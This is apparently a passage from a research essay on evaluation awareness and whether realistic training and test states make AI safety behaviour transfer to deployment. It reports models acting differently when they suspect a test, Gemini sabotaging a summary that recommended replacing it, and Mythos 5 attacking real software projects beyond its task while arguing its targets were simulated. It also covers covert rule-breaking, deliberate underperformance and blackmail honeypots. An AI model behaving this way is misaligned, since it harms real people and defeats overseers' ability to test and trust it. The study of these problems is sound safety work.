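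One response is to measure how well people can detect the shift. *Bounding eval awareness* proposes giving a team of trusted experts, assisted by AI, access to two kinds of environment, one that resembles the tests and one that, like deployment, allows dangerous actions. The team explores both and tries to tell them apart, and a classifier fine-tuned on the team's transcripts tries too. If neither succeeds, a model of roughly expert ability probably can't either. *Bounding eval awareness* acknowledges that a model may still notice patterns that people miss and use them to decide where to look next. A commenter adds that if deployment involves a billion episodes, a far smaller set of tests can't show how recognisable the most obviously real one would be.

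Another response is to test models on real work. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests in Google's own alignment research code, where the assigned task itself gives the model an opportunity to weaken a safeguard. Gemini rarely suspected a test in these environments, and it never schemed without added prompts. Real work still needs some staging once its consequences have been removed. *If This Were a Test* gives the example of testing a model on a real grant proposal after the deadline, when a confirmation email could reveal that the proposal has already been submitted. Real tasks also don't stop a model from misbehaving at random. If the developer runs one perfect test for every real use, such a model's first misbehaviour is as likely to come in deployment as in a test.

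A third reply is to randomise the cues. If the developer puts the "SIM" tag on a random half of the constructed failed backups, the agent that relies on the tag is safe in only 79% of them, compared with 98% for the agent that ignores it. Training then tends to favour the second agent. Some people propose going further by adding test-like flaws to deployment, so that a flaw no longer indicates a test. *If This Were a Test* argues against this, because a developer can't safely corrupt information that the task depends on and can only imitate flaws that somebody has thought of. The agent could still detect a test from file modification times or how quickly a service responds. These objections are strong when a model is searching for signs of deployment, but weaker when an agent has picked up a shortcut by accident, since randomising a known cue during training removes one such shortcut.

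### Changing one cue at a time

A developer can measure how much the agent's behaviour depends on a feature by copying a state, changing only that feature and running the agent many times on both versions. For the migration, one version might have tidy logs and the other messy ones, with the same truncated backup in each. If the safe rate is the same in both, the tidiness of the logs probably doesn't matter, even if a judge easily notices it. Detecting an effect as small as a fall in the safe rate from 98% to 96% takes many runs, about 1,140 of each version for an 80% chance.

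Such tests have found both large and negligible effects. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a model-based investigator studied a scenario in which Gemini summarised a budget that recommended replacing it. Deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the rate of sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), one model wrote notes about which purchases had approval, and another acted on the notes. Telling the note-writing models that they were being evaluated changed the average rate of legitimate actions by 0.69 points, and telling the acting models changed it by 0.35. The effects on unauthorised actions were smaller. However, the effects varied between models, and an explicit announcement may differ from a suspicion that a model forms by itself.

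Anthropic edited the evidence in its incident transcripts and reran the models from the edited points. Clearer signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company, and it attacked much less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A realistic training state for Opus 4.7 would therefore need accurate signs of whether an attack is authorised, and more convincing servers might make little difference.

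How a developer arrives at the original state can bias the comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues warn against adjusting a scenario until the model misbehaves and then removing one element. The high rate of misbehaviour in the adjusted scenario may be partly due to luck or an accidental combination of details, so almost any change would lower it. They made their own adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models to reduce this problem. The Gemini investigator had revised its reconstruction until the misbehaviour recurred reliably, so some of the drop from 6.2% could have the same cause. A developer can check for this by making several irrelevant edits of similar length and seeing whether the rate falls after those too.

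As with tells, testing cues separately can miss their combined effect. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, a small project by one researcher, found that no single inserted clause significantly affected refusals, but the combined effect was consistent with many small effects adding up. Järviniemi and colleagues varied all the cues at random in the same experiment, which makes it possible to estimate the combined effect. Their statistical model adds the separate effects, so it would need extra terms to capture a cue that matters only when another is present. For example, a live payment record might change the agent's behaviour only when nobody appears to be watching.

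## What experiments show about realism and transfer

How real a state looks to an agent may affect how it behaves there. Training on realistic states may also make safe behaviour more likely to last in deployment. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other. A developer can test the first on a finished model by changing how real a state seems and rerunning the model. Testing the second requires training several copies of a model on different states, which costs far more.

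### Models that suspect a test

The simplest evidence comes from comparing models by how often they mention being tested, and the results are mixed. In Lynch and colleagues' research-project scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suspicious of 12 models and secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. The other eleven models did so only once in 220 runs. Recognising the scenario as a test could explain both the suspicion and the tampering. But the researchers had also refined the scenario on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may contain details that provoke tampering from that model. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, described below, the more suspicious Claude models by contrast misbehaved less.

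A developer with access to a model's activations can find a direction that represents being tested and subtract it while the model reruns the same states. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes such an experiment. The model misbehaved more often in some tests after researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested, which suggests that this recognition had been preventing some misbehaviour.

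Such an experiment needs a control, because subtracting anything from a model's activations can make the model generally less careful. Subtracting a random direction of the same size would show how much of the change comes from this general effect. The original direction may also represent something else, such as exam-style formatting, as Devbunova found with some probes.

Making the states themselves more realistic did not produce clearer results. Concerning behaviour rose in three of the four targets that Ahlqvist and colleagues tested and fell in the fourth.

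### Telling a model that its target is real

The July 2026 incident allowed a more direct test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the original task, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it attacked a software project with malicious code and referred to its human targets as "personas". UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

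*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* explains how the institute replayed that run. Its researchers stopped the recorded episode just before the model submitted the malicious code and had the standard software condense the history into a summary, as scaffolds do in long episodes. They then edited the summary and restarted the model from it. Each edit suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet. An internal version of Petri simulated all further tool results, so the model's actions could not reach anyone.

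The researchers gave Mythos 5 each edited summary, then had it continue its task for up to 50 turns in some runs and answer questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task in others. With about four edits, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 edits.

Only an instruction made a large difference. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%, which is still far below 100%. Information about what it was allowed to do affected this model's behavior more than information about whether its target was real.

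The rest of the summary described an attack already under way, which could have weakened the effect of the edits. In at least one run, Mythos 5 noticed that the summary contradicted itself. A model that had learned early on that the maintainer was real might never have planned the attack. A model could also have noticed that its tool results were invented. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it suspected a simulation too often.

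The gap between what models say and what they do also depends on what they are asked. Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said real people would be harmed. When models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### When the task shapes the belief

The replays suggest that a model can act first and then decide whether the situation is real, the reverse of the order researchers usually assume. The institute's researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human who uses AI coding tools would have the same file.

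All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It was also more likely to call the maintainer simulated the further it got with the task, although the evidence for this had not grown stronger. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, probably driven by the aim of finishing the task, but they offer this as a hypothesis because they had no access to the training process.

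If they are right, the decision to attack can lead a model to remark that "this is only a simulation", rather than the other way around. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* recommends treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it is in one.

Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. More realistic states would not necessarily help with an agent that never considers who might be harmed.

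### Why newer Claude models attacked less

To see how common the behaviour was, the institute generated 100 cybersecurity challenges with Petri. Each started from a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge, and the researchers recorded whether the model then tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside it. They also classified the reasons models gave for holding back:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
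|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows show why a low rate is hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it could behave worse where attacking is easier. Similarly, if a constructed training state includes a sign-up page that the agent can't get past, the agent may earn a reward for safe behaviour even though only the page stopped it from doing harm.

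Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they were also much better at recognising the challenges as tests of alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The institute therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at spotting tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

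If Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it recognised a test, and otherwise attacked in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 does, it would have to recognise 99.5% of tests to reach an overall attack rate of 0.3%. Such reliable recognition would be difficult, so better training probably accounts for at least some of the improvement. But models recognise tests without mentioning it, and even a slight suspicion may make a model hold back, so this calculation can't rule out recognition as the full explanation.

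In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. It might therefore attack a real network less often than the simulated one, although its attacks broke the rules of the simulated task too.

### Anti-scheming training

Training can make a model more likely to recognise tests, which makes it harder to measure how the training affected the model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training data, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. After training, the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested.

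The researchers tried to separate the two effects by altering the models' reasoning about whether they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning expressed awareness of a test and more common when it expressed the opposite. The researchers concluded that awareness might account for part of the reduction.

This intervention can mislead in both directions. It may understate the role of awareness, because deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning doesn't remove a suspicion the model holds without stating it. It may also overstate that role, because inserting a sentence that says the situation is real may act as a hint about how to behave. A useful check is to give the same edited reasoning to the original model and the trained one. If the trained model still takes far fewer covert actions when both have been told the situation is real, training has probably changed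 more than its ability to recognise tests.

### Training on close matches and on unlike material

The most informative training comparison concerns how closely the training resembles the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it then misbehaved in three honeypots, scenarios built to tempt a model into misconduct. The model had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

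Some of the training data closely matched these tests. In each of its generated scenarios, the AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In the other main dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice in an ordinary chat, where the AI has no tools and nothing at stake.

| Training data | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Close matches, model declines the temptation | 15% |
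| Close matches, answers with more ethical reasoning | 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice chats, without the final rewriting of answers | 19% |
| Advice chats, with rewritten answers | 1% |

Training on 3 million tokens of advice chats achieved the same rate as training on 85 million tokens of close matches. The model trained on advice chats also did better in Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broader set of audits that neither dataset imitated. Training on close matches did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits. Similarly, Anthropic had trained a released model, Sonnet 4.5, on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

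A developer who trains an agent on failed backups and then tests it on other failed backups could be misled in the same way. The test score would improve even if the agent had learned nothing about, say, checking a list of servers before deleting them.

Training data that differs from the test isn't better simply because it differs. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the advice chats worked slightly less well than the plainest data that closely matched the test. Most of the improvement came from answers that explained why an action was right, which helped with both kinds of scenario.

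The comparison also doesn't test realism directly, because neither dataset was an attempt to copy deployment and the researchers measured success in constructed scenarios. Its lesson may apply better to ethical dilemmas than to the migration. An agent that drops the table after a silent failure may have good values but fail to check the backup file, and advice about honesty would not obviously teach it to check.

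Kutasov and colleagues think Sonnet 4 originally misbehaved because it took the honeypots for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in fiction. To change how models expect AIs to behave, they trained them on generated stories in which AIs behave well and on documents about the constitution. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. An unrealistic scenario can thus affect a model by resembling fiction, whether or not it resembles a test.

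They also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in the research-sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. Many companies give their agents their own names. If every constructed state uses the model's usual name, some of the safe behaviour could be lost in products that use a different one, and no judge of realism would mark the usual name as a flaw.

### Making training environments more like agent work

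When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the environments for teaching harmlessness were chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues believe this was largely why the model misbehaved in the honeypots, where it acts as an agent. To test whether making the training environments more like agentic settings would help, they took chat environments containing harmful requests, kept the users' messages, and added longer, more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that the model never needed.

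During reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards, training on a mix that included these environments reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots faster than training on the plain chats alone. The difference was small but significant, and it is notable because the added tools served only to make the states look more like an agent's.

The result still doesn't isolate the effect of realism. Tools and system prompts changed together, and some of the new system prompts described circumstances that supposedly made helping with the harmful request acceptable, so those states may have been harder as well as more varied. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity. The honeypots also can't show whether the gain would appear in deployment.

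Studies of agents' skills make stronger claims about realism but don't address safety. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues at the data company Surge AI describe a simulated computer-parts retailer with over 2,500 linked records, 23 tools and deliberate imperfections such as conflicting timestamps. They trained the model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-support tasks there. Its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, and it improved by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points on three outside benchmarks.

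Mehta and colleagues suggest that realism, task quality and task variety all contributed to these gains, but comparing the same model before and after training can't separate those causes. More skill also doesn't make an agent safer. The institute's researchers suggest that Mythos 5 attacked more often than Opus 4.8 partly because it was more capable, since obstacles were the main thing that stopped both models. An agent trained in a realistic environment could get better at completing migrations, including the step that destroys the only copy of the orders.

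### An experiment that varies only realism

A direct test of realism in training would use copies of one model, the same hazards and the same rewards, and would vary how closely the states resemble deployment. For destructive mistakes by coding agents, it could have four arms:

| Arm | Training material |
|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary tasks only |
| Plain | Invented files and results, tidy logs, a formal user |
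| Realistic | A real scaffold and code, with failures produced by running real software |
| Advice | Chats in which users ask how to handle the same hazards |

The researcher would make each plain state by rewriting a realistic one. A script would confirm that both versions had the same truncated backup at the same step, and that the agent could ask the same person for help. Judges and a trained classifier would then measure how much each version differed from real sessions. If the untrained model behaved very differently in the two versions, the rewriting might have changed the difficulty of the task, or the model might have recognised the plain version as a test. All arms should also include sound migrations.

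The final test would use real sessions from code repositories and companies that contributed nothing to training. Failed backups alone would be too rare, so the test would have to cover several hazards, such as overwriting unsaved work or deleting another user's files. The researcher should select sessions by their hazard, not by what the original agent did. Each session would resume in an isolated copy of its original files, where commands actually run.

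An agent could tell from its isolation that it is being tested, so some of the evidence should come from live use. Consenting companies could run the agents with a gate that holds every destructive command until a person approves it. The researcher would then learn what the agent had tried to do before any data was lost.

**Outcomes.** The main outcome is the share of real hazardous states in which the agent takes the destructive action, determined from its commands and the resulting files. The researcher should also measure how much legitimate work each agent completes in sound states, and how often it mentions a test. Every agent should face new constructed states of its own type as well, which gives:

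transfer loss = safe rate on constructed states − safe rate on real states

If the plain arm had a larger transfer loss than the realistic arm and worse behaviour on the real states, that would indicate that the realism gap had mattered. If the two arms did equally well on the real states, the extra realism would have been unnecessary for those hazards.

**Sample size.** All the agents should face the same real states, because paired comparisons need fewer of them. Let δ be the difference between two agents' rates of destructive action, and let D be the share of states in which only one of them acts destructively. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of states needed is about:

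n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − δ²))² / δ²

Suppose the plain agent acts destructively in 10% of states, the realistic agent in 5%, and both in 3%. Then only the plain agent does so in 7% of states, and only the realistic agent in 2%. The difference between their rates, δ, is 0.05, the share of states where they differ, D, is 0.09, and the number of states needed, n, is about 280. If the agents were tested on different states, each would need about 430.

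Training the same model twice on the same data also gives somewhat different agents, and adding test states doesn't correct for this. If the rate of destructive action varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, using one run per arm adds a standard error of 2.8 points to the measured difference between arms. The chance of detecting a 5-point difference with 280 states then falls to about a third. Using eight runs per arm would reduce the added error to 1 point, and the researcher would then need about 400 states to bring the chance back to 80%. They would need still more if some states came from the same repository.

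Developers often continue training a model after its safety training. An agent that learns to check its backups could lose the habit if later training rewards it only for finishing migrations quickly, so the researcher should repeat the test after further reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on constitutional documents survived later reinforcement learning, but the environments used in that later training were aimed at harmlessness. In separate work on automated alignment research, Anthropic did not test whether improvements lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
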